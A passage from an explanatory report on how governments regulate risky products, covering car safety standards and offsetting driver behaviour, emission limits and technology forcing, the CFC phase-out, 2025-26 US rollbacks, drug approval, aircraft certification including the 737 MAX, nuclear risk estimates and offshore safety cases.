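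The other reason is that carmakers installed some of the equipment before any rule required it. In a later NHTSA report, *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS* (2024), Simons, Blincoe and Kahane try to separate the effect of the standards from that of voluntary installation. They estimate that safety technology saved more than 860,000 lives from 1968 to 2019, and credit federal standards with 552,174 of them, or 64%. In its press release, *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives*, NHTSA credits the standards with all 860,000.

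Even the 64% depends on the debatable assumption that, without a rule, the share of new cars with each device would have stayed where it was just before NHTSA formally proposed one. If that share was 30% and later reached 100%, the report counts 30% as voluntary and credits the standard with the other 70%. But carmakers would probably have kept adding popular devices without a rule. Stability control was spreading quickly before it became compulsory, so the method probably gives that standard too much credit. The method could also give standards too little credit, because some carmakers may have installed equipment early in response to a rule they expected.

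### Did drivers take more risks?

In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that the standards had saved no lives overall. His most confident conclusion, quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023), was that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate".

He reasons that drivers trade safety against other goods, such as time. Speeding saves time but raises the risk of a crash. If belts and padding make a crash less likely to kill the driver, he argues, the driver has less reason to go slowly and will speed more. The faster driving offsets some of the gain in safety and puts pedestrians, whom belts and padding don't protect, at greater risk.

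Peltzman examined the safety features that became mandatory in the 1960s, including belts, energy-absorbing steering columns, stronger windscreens, dual brakes and padded dashboards (Econlib, *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*). Engineering studies implied that road deaths would have been 20% higher without such devices. Peltzman used data from before the standards to predict how many people would have died without them, and found that actual deaths were about as high as predicted. Fewer people seemed to be dying inside cars, but more pedestrians were dying and there were more non-fatal accidents. In a longer monograph the same year, *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (Peltzman, 1975), he described the evidence more cautiously, as consistent with "some increase in driver risk-taking".

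In *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (1977), Leon Robertson cited several studies that had found large reductions in deaths among people in cars with the required equipment. Peltzman had relied on national death totals and economic trends, which can't show whether the cars that hit pedestrians were the new, safer ones.

Another weakness was that Peltzman's figures ended in 1972, when many people still drove cars built before the standards. Kahane later estimated that safety technology prevented about 5% of potential deaths among vehicle occupants that year, far less than the 20% in the engineering studies. Meanwhile, the large generation born after the Second World War had reached the age at which people drive most dangerously. A 5% effect would be hard to see in national totals under those conditions, so its absence from them does not prove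 that drivers had cancelled it out.

With more years of data, Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, again found some extra risk-taking, but the direct benefits of the safety devices were much larger. The best support for complete offsetting comes from motor racing. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* estimates that safety changes in Formula One between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average, because drivers became more reckless. But ordinary drivers have much less reason to turn a safety margin into speed than racing drivers, who do it for a living.

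Peltzman was probably right that bolder driving offsets some of the benefit of safety standards, but wrong about how much. NHTSA's totals may therefore be too high. Its evaluations of belts and airbags mostly measure how likely people are to die once a crash happens, so they would miss extra crashes caused by bolder driving. Kahane's model also assumes that people would have driven the same way without the technology.

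The standards would have saved more money than they cost even if the estimated savings were much too high. Simons and colleagues put the cost of equipment attributable to the standards, including extra fuel, at $586 billion over 52 years. They estimate savings of $2,268 billion in medical care, lost work, property damage and similar costs, without counting the value people place on staying alive and healthy. That estimate would have to fall by about three-quarters before the costs exceeded the savings. Safety equipment cost about $2,400 in the average 2019 car, of which about $1,600 was attributable to the standards.

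### Crash ratings

Carmakers also improved their cars under pressure from safety ratings, which are not binding. NHTSA began publishing crash-test results for buyers in the late 1970s and now awards up to five stars. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, runs its own tests. For its 50th anniversary, it crashed a 1959 Chevrolet Bel Air into a 2009 Chevrolet Malibu. The Bel Air's cabin collapsed. Measurements from the crash-test dummies suggested that its driver would have died, while the Malibu's driver would probably have avoided serious injury. IIHS credits both federal standards and consumer ratings for such improvements.

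Safety ratings make it easier for buyers to compare how safe cars are, so a careful maker can charge for its extra work. Ratings can also change faster than law. In 2012 IIHS introduced a test in which only the front corner of the car hits a barrier. Several luxury models did badly, and carmakers redesigned their cars' structures to do better, even though no federal standard required such a test.

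But such pressure depends on buyers who care about safety, and it works best for dangers to the buyers themselves, since pedestrians don't choose the cars that hit them. A poor rating also leaves the car on sale, often to people who can't afford a better one, whereas Congress wanted everyone to have basic protection regardless of income. Global NCAP, an organisation that promotes crash ratings worldwide, says the best approach combines "regulatory push" and "demand pull". Mashaw and Harfst agree that something like a market for safety has appeared since the 1990s, but they doubt that it can replace mandatory standards.

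### Cars that drive themselves

Automated vehicles bring back the question of who causes crashes, because a manufactured product now does the driving. The 1966 act gives NHTSA authority over these vehicles' equipment, but the agency's standards cover parts such as brakes, belts and fuel tanks, not how well software makes decisions at a junction. States have traditionally regulated driving skill by licensing people.

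NHTSA's first step was to order companies, in June 2021, to report crashes involving automated driving systems and the more advanced kinds of driver assistance. Fodouop (2023), in *The Road to Optimal Safety*, criticises the order as late and weak. By then, he writes, crashes involving such systems had killed ten people in five years. The National Transportation Safety Board, a separate federal body that investigates accidents, had publicly urged NHTSA to set requirements instead of leaving companies to define safety themselves, but the order set no such requirements. It also asked companies to describe crashes in a text box on a form, although the vehicles' sensors can record a terabyte of data in less than an hour.

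A duty to report can still matter if the agency enforces it. In October 2023, a car struck a pedestrian in San Francisco, and a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, then hit her and dragged her along the road. Cruise left the dragging out of its first reports to NHTSA. California suspended the company's permits, Cruise recalled its fleet to change the software, and in 2024 it agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty over the incomplete reports.

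Recalls have also become a way to regulate software. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars, nearly all it had sold in the United States, to strengthen the controls that keep drivers attentive while they use its Autopilot system. It sent the change over the internet. Such a recall is much cheaper than replacing parts and reaches far more of the affected cars, which weakens one of the older objections to recalls. But it still happens after the cars are on the road, and usually after people have been hurt.

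Federal standards for automated driving have moved more slowly. In 2025 NHTSA loosened the reporting order and announced plans to amend standards that assume a human driver, such as those for gear selectors and windscreen wipers. The amendments would make it easier to sell vehicles without manual controls. At the end of that year, there was still no federal standard for how well an automated system must drive.

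Fodouop wants NHTSA to collect data from the vehicles, reconstruct each crash in simulation, and tighten its standards as it learns. He accepts that strict rules could lead to more deaths if they delay vehicles that drive better than people. His proposal would meet judges' old demand for evidence from real roads, since companies already gather it. But NHTSA would need engineers who can check the companies' simulations, and he found that it had not begun to build that capacity.

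## What have pollution limits shown about forcing firms to innovate?

In *Experiments in technology forcing*, Gerard and Lave (2007) argue that how a government carries out a technology-forcing rule strongly affects which technologies appear and how fast they spread. They compare the rules for catalytic converters and airbags. Catalytic converters, which clean a car's exhaust, were on most new American cars within five years of the Clean Air Act of 1970, while airbags became compulsory in new cars almost three decades after the government first proposed them.

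Congress set performance standards that required new cars to emit about 90% less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons (mostly unburnt fuel) by 1975, and about 90% less nitrogen oxides by 1976. In 1970 it was not clear how anyone would meet these standards, according to the National Academies' *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006).

Congress had reason to doubt that carmakers would cut emissions without being forced to. The engineer Eugène Houdry had built a rudimentary catalytic converter by the late 1950s, after learning how exhaust was polluting the air in Los Angeles, but the carmakers did not adopt it. According to Live Science's *California declared war on smog in the 1970s*, the government accused them of conspiring for years to keep emission controls off the market, and they settled the antitrust case. When regulators base limits on what an industry says it can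 do, they rely on firms that benefit from saying they can do little.

### From "impossible" to standard equipment

Carmakers called the new limits technically impossible, according to EBSCO's *Automakers Introduce the Catalytic Converter*. Lee Iacocca of Ford warned that the limits could stop car production in 1975. The fine for selling a car that broke them was up to $10,000, more than most cars cost. The threat of enforcement was hard to believe because fining an unprepared industry would have shut it down.

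The act therefore let the head of the EPA suspend the limits for one year if carmakers could not meet them. Vinsel's *Establishing the State of the Art* describes the hearings and technical assessments the agency ran between 1972 and 1975 to decide whether to do so. A carmaker had to show that it had tried in good faith and that the technology was not available. The EPA refused the first requests in 1972. The carmakers sued, and a federal appeals court sent the decision back to the agency in February 1973. The judges thought a mistaken refusal could cripple the industry, while a mistaken suspension would mean somewhat dirtier air for a year.

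By then Honda had weakened the claim that the limits were impossible to meet. Its CVCC engine lit a small pocket of fuel-rich mixture, which then ignited a much leaner mixture in the main cylinder. The fuel burned more completely, and the engine met the 1975 limits in EPA tests without a catalyst. Detroit's carmakers objected that what worked in a small Honda would not work in a large American car. Honda bought a Chevrolet Impala, modified its V8 engine in the same way and passed the test again.

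In April 1973 the EPA granted the year's delay anyway. EPA's *Decision of the Administrator* (1973) lists five applicants: American Motors, Chrysler, Ford, General Motors and International Harvester. The agency still set interim limits in place of the suspended ones, and made them stricter in California, where it expected carmakers to need catalysts. General Motors put catalysts on nearly all its 1975 cars, partly because catalysts let engineers tune the engine to use less fuel.

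The first converters passed exhaust over a coating of platinum and palladium, which turned carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons into carbon dioxide and water. Lead ruins this coating, and refiners had added lead to petrol for decades to stop engines knocking, so regulators also needed a rule for fuel. From 1974 the EPA required cars with converters to use unleaded petrol, according to *Policy Evolution Under the Clean Air Act*. In 1985 the EPA ordered a 90% cut in the lead that remained in leaded petrol, and a full ban followed after 1995. Lead in the air fell by 94% between 1980 and 1999, by the EPA's figures. Lead damages children's brains, so a rule introduced partly to protect converters produced one of the act's largest health benefits.

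Nitrogen oxides were harder to remove. A "three-way" catalyst can remove them along with the other two pollutants, but only if the engine keeps its mix of air and fuel within a narrow range. Carburettors could not control the mix that precisely, so carmakers had to add an oxygen sensor in the exhaust and a computer to adjust the fuel. Most new cars had this equipment by 1981. Ann Johnson, a historian of technology, points out that nobody in the 1970s expected exhaust rules to lead to computers in cars (Johnson (2016), in *Environmental regulation and technological development in the U.S. auto industry*).

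Meanwhile, Congress and the EPA postponed the deadlines several more times, until Congress set a final schedule in 1977. The limits below come from *Milestones*, an EPA chronology.

| Pollutant | Limit in grams per mile | Original deadline | Model year in which it took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbons | 0.41 | 1975 | 1980 |
| Carbon monoxide | 3.4 | 1975 | 1981, with waivers for some models |
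| Nitrogen oxides | 0.4 | 1976 | 1994 |

Carmakers were right that they could not meet the original dates across their whole range, but the limits proved achievable with more time. The extensions did little to weaken the limits on hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide, because interim standards still forced carmakers to cut emissions. For nitrogen oxides, Congress loosened the limit to 1.0 gram per mile in 1977, and the original limit did not become binding until 1994.

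### The chemicals that destroyed ozone

In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were rising into the upper atmosphere and destroying the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet light. Firms used CFCs in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, and to clean electronics. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. In 1987 the Montreal Protocol, an international treaty, required a 50% cut in the main CFCs, and governments later tightened this to a complete phase-out in rich countries by 1996.

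DuPont, an American company, made about a quarter of the world's CFCs. It began looking for substitutes in the 1970s but largely stopped around 1980, when new rules seemed unlikely. The substitutes cost several times as much to make, so nobody would buy them while CFCs were legal. In 1986 DuPont said it could have them ready in about five years if regulation created a market, and it supported international limits.

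DuPont stood to gain from limits on CFCs. CFCs were an old, low-margin product that brought in only about 2% of its revenue, and the company had a lead in the chemicals that might replace them. A treaty would also bind its European competitors, while American rules alone would not.

DuPont's commercial position doesn't fully explain what it did. In early March 1988, its chairman was still telling senators that the science did not justify ending CFC production. Later that month, a panel led by NASA reported that ozone was thinning over populated northern countries, and DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. The company had little to lose commercially by changing its position, and the new evidence seems to have determined when it did so. But the prospect of regulation had to come first, because it made research into substitutes worth paying for.

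DuPont's products also replaced the old chemicals in only part of the market. Many electronics makers switched to water-based cleaning or redesigned their processes so that circuit boards needed no cleaning. Few of these firms had been looking for such methods before the treaty. According to the EPA, the phase-out of the most damaging chemicals went four to six years faster, covered 13 more chemicals and cost 30% less than predicted in 1990. The main drawback is that some of the substitutes, the hydrofluorocarbons, are powerful greenhouse gases, and governments agreed in 2016 to phase them down.

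### When the technology did not come

In 1990 California tried to force carmakers to produce electric cars by requiring the seven largest to make 2% of the cars they sold in the state emission-free by 1998, 5% by 2001 and 10% by 2003. Battery power was the only practical way to comply, but the batteries of the time were heavy and expensive and gave a range of perhaps 100 miles. In 1996 the state dropped the quotas for the years before 2003. After carmakers sued, it let them meet most of the remaining obligation with hybrids and very clean petrol cars. General Motors leased about a thousand of its EV1 electric cars and later crushed most of them.

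Supporters plausibly credit the mandate with sustaining research on batteries and hybrids, but it did not produce a mass-market electric car anywhere near its deadlines.

California's regulators had less developed technology to work with than the EPA had, though they were not obviously less determined. In 1970 a crude catalyst already existed, and the remaining work was to make it durable and cheap and to protect it from lead. Several of the CFC substitutes were known compounds that needed factories and toxicity tests. But a good battery needed advances in chemistry that took another two decades.

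It also mattered that other companies could profit by proving the reluctant firms wrong. Honda did so with its engine, and catalyst makers had a large new market to win. The EPA could use their results to challenge Detroit's testimony. In the 1990s, by contrast, no carmaker had an affordable long-range electric car to show the California regulators.

Results also depend on how buyers react to the technology. Drivers barely notice a catalytic converter, but they have to change how they travel if an electric car has a short range, and seat belt interlocks annoyed them so much that Congress banned them. The airbag rule was also easier to undo than the 1970 exhaust limits, because it came from an agency, whereas only Congress could permanently change the limits.

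In 1976 the US Supreme Court upheld state pollution limits that a power company said it had no feasible way to meet. Johnson credits the pollution rules of the 1970s with making scrubbers, which remove sulphur from chimney gases, commercially viable and around 90% efficient by about 1980.

### Did the limits cost less than predicted?

The cases of the catalyst and the CFC phase-out suggest that industry, and even regulators, exaggerate what rules will cost. Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (2000), in *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates*, compared predicted costs with later assessments for 25 environmental and workplace-safety rules. The predictions were too high for 12 rules and too low for 6.

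Much of the overestimate arose because agencies expected rules to remove more pollution than they did. Suppose an agency expects a rule to remove 100 tons of pollution at $10 a ton, for a total of $1,000. If firms remove only 70 tons at the same cost per ton, the rule costs $700, which is 30% less than predicted, but only because it removed 30% less pollution. Harrington and his colleagues found that such errors were common. For EPA and OSHA rules, the predicted cost per unit of pollution or risk removed was too low about as often as it was too high.

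By contrast, rules that used economic incentives, such as tradable permits, consistently had lower unit costs than predicted, partly because of inventions nobody had foreseen when the agency issued the rule. Under these rules, a firm earns money for every extra ton of pollution it removes, so it has a reason to keep looking for cheaper methods after it has met the minimum.

Agencies get benefits wrong as well. *Presume Much*, a critical essay from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, describes a later set of reviews by the research institute Resources for the Future. Of the 22 rules or requirements reviewed, agencies had overestimated the benefits of 10 by at least 25%, been roughly right about 6 and underestimated the benefits of the other 6.

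Errors of this size would not change the finding that the benefits of the Clean Air Act as a whole exceed its costs. Congress ordered the EPA to compare the two. The agency's first study, in 1997, put the benefits from 1970 to 1990 at about $22 trillion and the costs at about half a trillion. Even its low estimate of the benefits was more than ten times the cost. A second study, in 2011, estimated that the 1990 amendments would produce about $2 trillion in benefits in 2020, at a cost of $65 billion.

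Nearly all of that value comes from people living longer because they breathe fewer fine particles, so the totals depend on how many deaths particles cause and what a longer life is worth. The 1997 study also assumed that without the act, pollution controls would have stayed as they were in 1970, although some states would surely have tightened theirs. A large total for the whole act doesn't show whether tightening the limits further would be worthwhile.

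### Jobs, productivity and the Porter hypothesis

The costs of the Clean Air Act fell unevenly because it imposes stricter rules on factories in counties where the air fails a national standard, known as nonattainment counties. Economists can therefore compare similar factories under stricter and looser rules. Greenstone made this comparison for 1972 to 1987 in *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Industrial Activity* and found that, relative to counties with cleaner air, nonattainment counties lost about 590,000 jobs, $37 billion of capital and $75 billion of output in polluting industries.

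These are not net losses for the country. If a foundry closes in Ohio and expands in Tennessee, the comparison counts the change in both places, though the country may have lost no jobs. The figure also averages about 40,000 jobs a year, in a manufacturing workforce that Legal Planet's *Jobs and Environmental Regulation* (2022) puts at 17 million. The losses were still serious for the towns concerned, and new jobs elsewhere may not have gone to the same people.

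In the 1990s the business scholar Michael Porter proposed a more optimistic view, now known as the Porter hypothesis. He argued that strict, well-designed environmental rules can make firms more competitive by pushing them to find improvements that save more money than they spend on compliance. Pollution is often wasted material, he argued, and managers overlook ways to reduce it that would save money. Economists objected that firms already have a reason to look for such savings and shouldn't need a regulator to find them.

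Studies of pollution limits mostly support the claim that rules stimulate innovation, but give little support to the stronger claim that firms end up better off. Adam Jaffe and Karen Palmer found in 1997 that when compliance costs rose in an American industry, it later spent more on research but did not obtain more patents. Greenstone, List and Syverson found in *The Effects of Environmental Regulation on the Competitiveness of U.S. Manufacturing* that stricter air rules were associated with a fall of about 2.6% in the productivity of the polluting plants that survived. Rules on carbon monoxide were an exception and seem to have raised productivity, especially at refineries.

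Porter's idea that strict limits can pay for themselves fits individual firms better than whole industries. Honda established itself in the American market, and DuPont gained a market for its new chemicals, because each was better prepared than its rivals when the rule arrived. The average firm had no such advantage and bore the cost of complying. The rules were mainly meant to protect people who breathe the air, so this is not an argument against them, but governments should not promise that firms will recover the cost of strict limits.

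### How durable are the limits?

Since 2025 the US government has dismantled much of its newer pollution law. On 12 February 2026 the EPA withdrew its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases from vehicles endanger the public, along with every federal greenhouse gas standard for cars and trucks. It argued that the Clean Air Act covers only pollutants with local or regional effects. In September it repealed the carbon limits for power plants. States and environmental groups have challenged both decisions, and the vehicle case was still pending on 19 November (Jones (2026), in *GHG Emission Standards Face Federal Court Tests*).

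California may set its own limits for cars if the EPA grants a waiver. In 2025 Congress also cancelled three waivers, including one for a plan to end sales of new petrol cars by 2035. It used a procedure meant for federal rules, although the Senate parliamentarian and Congress's auditors had said that waivers are not rules, according to Harvard's environmental and energy law programme (EELP). California has sued. That summer Congress also cut the fine for missing federal fuel-economy standards to zero, although the standards themselves remained in law.

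The EPA estimated that its February repeal of the endangerment finding and vehicle greenhouse gas standards would save over $1.3 trillion, but did not estimate the costs to public health (Harvard EELP's *EPA Repealed the Endangerment Finding and GHG Emissions Standards for Motor Vehicles* (2026)). Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* (November 2026) projects 95,000 early deaths between 2032 and 2050 from the EPA's repeals together with a possible weakening of other exhaust limits. For the power-plant repeal, it values the lost health benefits alone at more than twice the savings the EPA claims. These projections depend on guesses about how many electric cars people would have bought and how much electricity data centres will need, but omitting the deaths altogether is a worse method.

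The older limits have held up much better. In May 2026, the EPA proposed postponing the next round of exhaust standards from the 2027 to the 2029 model year, but it would keep the previous round, finished in 2014, which it called "well-established and highly effective" (EPA, 2026). In July, it proposed shorter warranties for emission controls on heavy trucks but left the numerical limits for nitrogen oxides alone (Guillén and Anchondo, *EPA taps brakes on Biden-era truck pollution rule*, 2026). In June, a federal appeals court refused to strike down a 2024 limit on soot (King, *DC Circuit rebuffs Trump bid to revoke Biden soot rule*, 2026).

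One likely reason is that firms have already paid for the older equipment and gain little from removing it. A technology-forcing limit lacks this protection before its deadline, when firms have yet to do most of the spending and the benefits have not appeared.

Carmakers' positions shifted with the politics. In 2024 their main trade association and Ford went to court to defend the EPA's new standards. After the government proposed total repeal, the association warned that this could make future policy swings more severe (Inside Climate News' *The First Casualty of Trump’s Climate Action Repeal*). By June 2026 manufacturers were asking the court not to bring the standards back, because they would need "drastic actions" to comply, such as restricting sales of petrol cars (Guillén, 2026, *Automakers urge court not to reinstate Biden climate standards*). The industry's record since 1970 is a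 reason to discount such warnings, but this one partly results from the repeal, since companies had by then cut back the electric models they would have needed to comply. Ford wrote off $19.5 billion of its investment in electric vehicles, and Stellantis took a charge of $26.5 billion.

Losses like these may make the next standard harder to enforce. Suppose preparing for a limit costs a carmaker $1 billion, and being unprepared when the government enforces it costs $3 billion. A firm that is sure of enforcement will prepare. But if a firm sees only a one-in-four chance of enforcement, its expected loss from waiting is $750 million, which is less than the cost of preparing, so it waits. If its competitors reason the same way, none of them will be ready by the deadline, and the government will have to postpone it.

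## When must a firm get permission before it acts?

A carmaker that isn't ready for an emissions deadline can keep selling cars and hope that the government postpones the deadline. Under prior approval, which covers drugs, airliners and reactors, a firm can't earn anything from a product until the regulator approves it, so the firm has a strong reason to produce the evidence that the regulator wants. But prior approval also delays good products, which harms the people they would help.

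### Poisoned medicine and the duty to test

In 1937 the Massengill company began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, one of the first antibacterial drugs. Its chief chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poisonous chemical related to antifreeze, and added raspberry flavouring. The company's laboratory checked the mixture's appearance, taste and smell, according to The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*, but nobody tested whether it was toxic, and no law required them to. The mixture killed 105 patients, many of them children, according to *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act*.

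The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had no power to act against a drug merely because it was unsafe. It could seize the bottles only because the label called the product an "elixir", a word reserved for drugs containing alcohol. Almost all of its 239 inspectors and chemists joined the search. They recovered about 234 of the 240 gallons, but less than six gallons had caused all the deaths.

The 1938 act that followed made companies send the FDA evidence of safety before selling a new drug. If the agency didn't object within 60 days, the company could sell the drug.

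Thalidomide, a sedative that many pregnant women took for morning sickness, put this system under strain. West German pharmacies had sold it since 1957. When an American company applied to sell it in 1960, Frances Kelsey, the FDA medical officer in charge, found the safety data inadequate. She kept asking for more, and each request restarted the 60-day review period. In late 1961 doctors in Germany and Australia linked the drug to severe birth defects, which affected about 10,000 babies worldwide. The company withdrew its application, but it had already given tablets to more than 1,000 American doctors to try on patients.

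Congress responded to the thalidomide disaster in 1962 by requiring "substantial evidence" that a new drug works, as well as proof of safety. This was an odd remedy, since thalidomide did work as a sedative. An article published by the Cato Institute (2024) points out that the FDA had not rejected thalidomide and might eventually have approved it. It quotes two drug researchers who believed that even the 1962 law would not have kept the drug off the market. They may be right, because rats and mice are much less sensitive to thalidomide than people are. But the law also ended approval by default and gave the FDA control over experiments on patients, and both changes addressed what had gone wrong.

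A company now starts by testing a compound in the laboratory and on animals. It then notifies the FDA that it wants to give the drug to people, and the agency has 30 days to object. The company usually tests the drug first on 20 to 100 volunteers to look for a safe dose, then on up to several hundred patients to look for common side effects and signs of benefit. A final round, often with several thousand patients, compares the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment. The company submits all the results to the FDA, which aims to decide on most applications in about ten months.

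This sequence reverses the burden of proof. Before 1938 the government had to show that something was wrong with a drug already on sale. Now a firm must show that a drug is safe before selling it. The order of the trials also limits the damage from a mistake, because few people take the drug while little is known about it.

Trials still miss rare harms. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none suffers a particular side effect, statisticians can be 95% confident only that it affects fewer than about one patient in 1,000. If ten million people took the drug, it could harm nearly 10,000 of them. The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, and its maker withdrew it in 2004 after a longer trial confirmed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

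### One failure in a billion hours

Aircraft makers also have to show in advance that their aircraft meet the rules. A company that designs an airliner applies to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for a type certificate, which approves the design. The company and the FAA settle which rules apply and how the company will show that it meets them. The company then does the analyses, ground tests and test flights. Once it has a type certificate, it needs a separate approval for its factory, and each finished aircraft needs its own certificate.

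The FAA limits how often a failure in an aircraft's systems may happen, based on how bad the failure would be. The figures below come from *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the FAA's guidance on the rule.

| Severity of failure | Typical effect | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
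| Hazardous | Death or serious injury of a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the last figure comes from the aim of keeping fatal accidents caused by system failures below one in 10 million flight hours. If a large aircraft has about 100 possible failures that could each cause such an accident, each may happen only once in a billion hours. If 1,000 aircraft of one model each fly 3,000 hours a year for 25 years, the fleet will fly 75 million hours, and any one of these failures will have about a 7.5% chance of ever occurring.

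Nobody can fly a prototype for a billion hours to check this, so engineers calculate the risk. If a sensor fails once in 100,000 hours, and a disaster requires two such sensors to fail in the same hour, the chance of disaster in any given hour is one in 10 billion. But multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the failures are independent. If ice can block both sensors at once, the true risk may be thousands of times higher. The FAA also requires that no single failure be able to cause a catastrophe, and it treats meeting the numerical target as evidence, but not proof, of safety.

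### How the Boeing 737 MAX passed

The 737 MAX was a new version of an aircraft that the FAA had first certified in 1967. To compete with Airbus, Boeing gave it larger engines, but the larger engines affected its stability in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on one of the two sensors that measure the angle at which the aircraft meets the air.

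On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS more than 20 times on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. The pilots lost control, and all 189 people on board died. On 10 March 2019 a faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight from Addis Ababa, and 157 people died.

A single failed sensor could bring down a certified airliner because Boeing did not rate a malfunction of MCAS, the 737 MAX's flight-control software, as catastrophic, so the strictest requirements did not apply. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise a malfunction and correct it within seconds, but most pilots did not know that MCAS existed. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes a simulator test in which one of Boeing's own pilots took more than ten seconds to respond, compared with the four seconds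 assumed in federal guidelines, and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing did not share the test result with the FAA, and no rule required it to.

The FAA had also handed much of the checking to Boeing. The agency has delegated some work to manufacturers' employees for more than 50 years, because they know the product and the agency has too few engineers. The manufacturer still pays these employees while they act for the government. In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks for the 737 MAX, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91. In a Boeing survey that year, 39% of respondents who did this work said they had felt "undue pressure". In 2013 one employee doing this work had agreed to a plan not to present MCAS as a new function, because Boeing feared that a new function would mean more scrutiny and more pilot training.

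Delegation alone does not explain the crashes. American airlines had one passenger death between 2010 and 2018, while manufacturers were doing most of the certification work on their own aircraft. The committee's Democratic staff, who wrote its report, call the FAA's failure a case of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates. In 2021 the OIG, the Department of Transportation's independent auditor, found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that the FAA still did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

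Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020 with bipartisan support. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about systems that can override or alter a pilot's commands, and how they assume pilots will respond when those systems fail. The FAA approves the company employees who act on its behalf, and a supervisor who interferes with their work can face a fine. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) set common criteria for analysing failures across an airliner's systems, including its flight controls.

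Better rules have not removed the pressure. Senate Commerce Committee staff reported that Boeing improperly influenced FAA simulator tests of how fast pilots react to an MCAS failure, which were part of the effort to return the grounded 737 MAX to service. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX in flight because workers had not refitted four bolts, though nobody died. The panel's design was sound, so a stricter type certificate would not have helped. The FAA responded by limiting how many 737s Boeing could build.

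### Calculating the risk of a meltdown

An American company needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) before it builds or operates a commercial reactor. The company submits an analysis of how the plant would behave in accidents, and NRC engineers question it. An independent panel of experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, advises the commission, and opponents of the plant can demand a hearing.

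Under the original procedure, a utility got a permit to build and applied later for a licence to operate, so it could be refused after paying for construction. The Shoreham plant on Long Island cost about $6 billion and never sold power commercially, largely because state and local officials refused to help plan an evacuation. Since 1989, companies have been able to get a combined licence to build and operate before they start construction.

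Engineers estimate the chance of an accident by tracing each way it could happen and multiplying the probabilities of the steps. Suppose a plant loses outside power once in 30 years. It has two diesel generators, each of which fails to start one time in 50. If both fail, there is a one-in-ten chance that the crew won't restore power before the fuel overheats. This sequence would damage the reactor core once in 750,000 years. Engineers repeat the exercise for burst pipes, fires and so on, and add up the results. The NRC's usual benchmark is a total of no more than one damaged core per 10,000 years of operation.

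As with aircraft sensors, the weak point is the assumption that failures are independent. Suppose a flood cuts outside power and disables both generators once in 1,000 years. If the crew has the same one-in-ten chance of failing, such a flood damages the core once in 10,000 years. That risk alone would reach the benchmark, and an analyst who left out the flood would miss it. At Fukushima in 2011, an earthquake cut the outside power and a tsunami flooded most of the backup generators.

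Experience suggests that such calculations have been somewhat optimistic. The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, with about one meltdown per 4,000 reactor-years, counting only Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and the three reactors at Fukushima. Five events are too few for a precise estimate, and the NRC regulated only one of these reactors. The method is still useful for comparing designs and finding their weakest parts, even if the final number is not very reliable.

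### Piper Alpha and the safety case

On 6 July 1988 workers on Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform in the North Sea, started a pump without knowing that the day shift had removed its safety valve for maintenance. Gas escaped and exploded. Neighbouring platforms kept pumping oil and gas towards the fire, and 167 people died.

British inspectors had been checking platforms against detailed rules about equipment. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, concluded in 1990 that this encouraged companies to comply with each rule without thinking about how a disaster might unfold. He recommended that every operator submit a safety case, a documented argument, with evidence, that its installation is safe enough for its stated use. British nuclear sites and large chemical plants already had to produce something similar. Cullen also wanted to take offshore safety away from the Department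 of Energy, which promoted oil production too.

Regulations adopted in 1992 put this into effect. An operator must identify what could cause a major accident, show how it controls each danger, and reduce the risks until further precautions would cost grossly more than they are worth. This is a management-based standard, but the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace-safety regulator, must also accept the safety case before the installation can operate.

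British waters have not seen another platform disaster on that scale. However, the quality of a safety case depends on its writers' willingness to look for hazards. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. In an official review, the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". He found that the people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had left many hazards unresolved.

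### Useful drugs that arrive late

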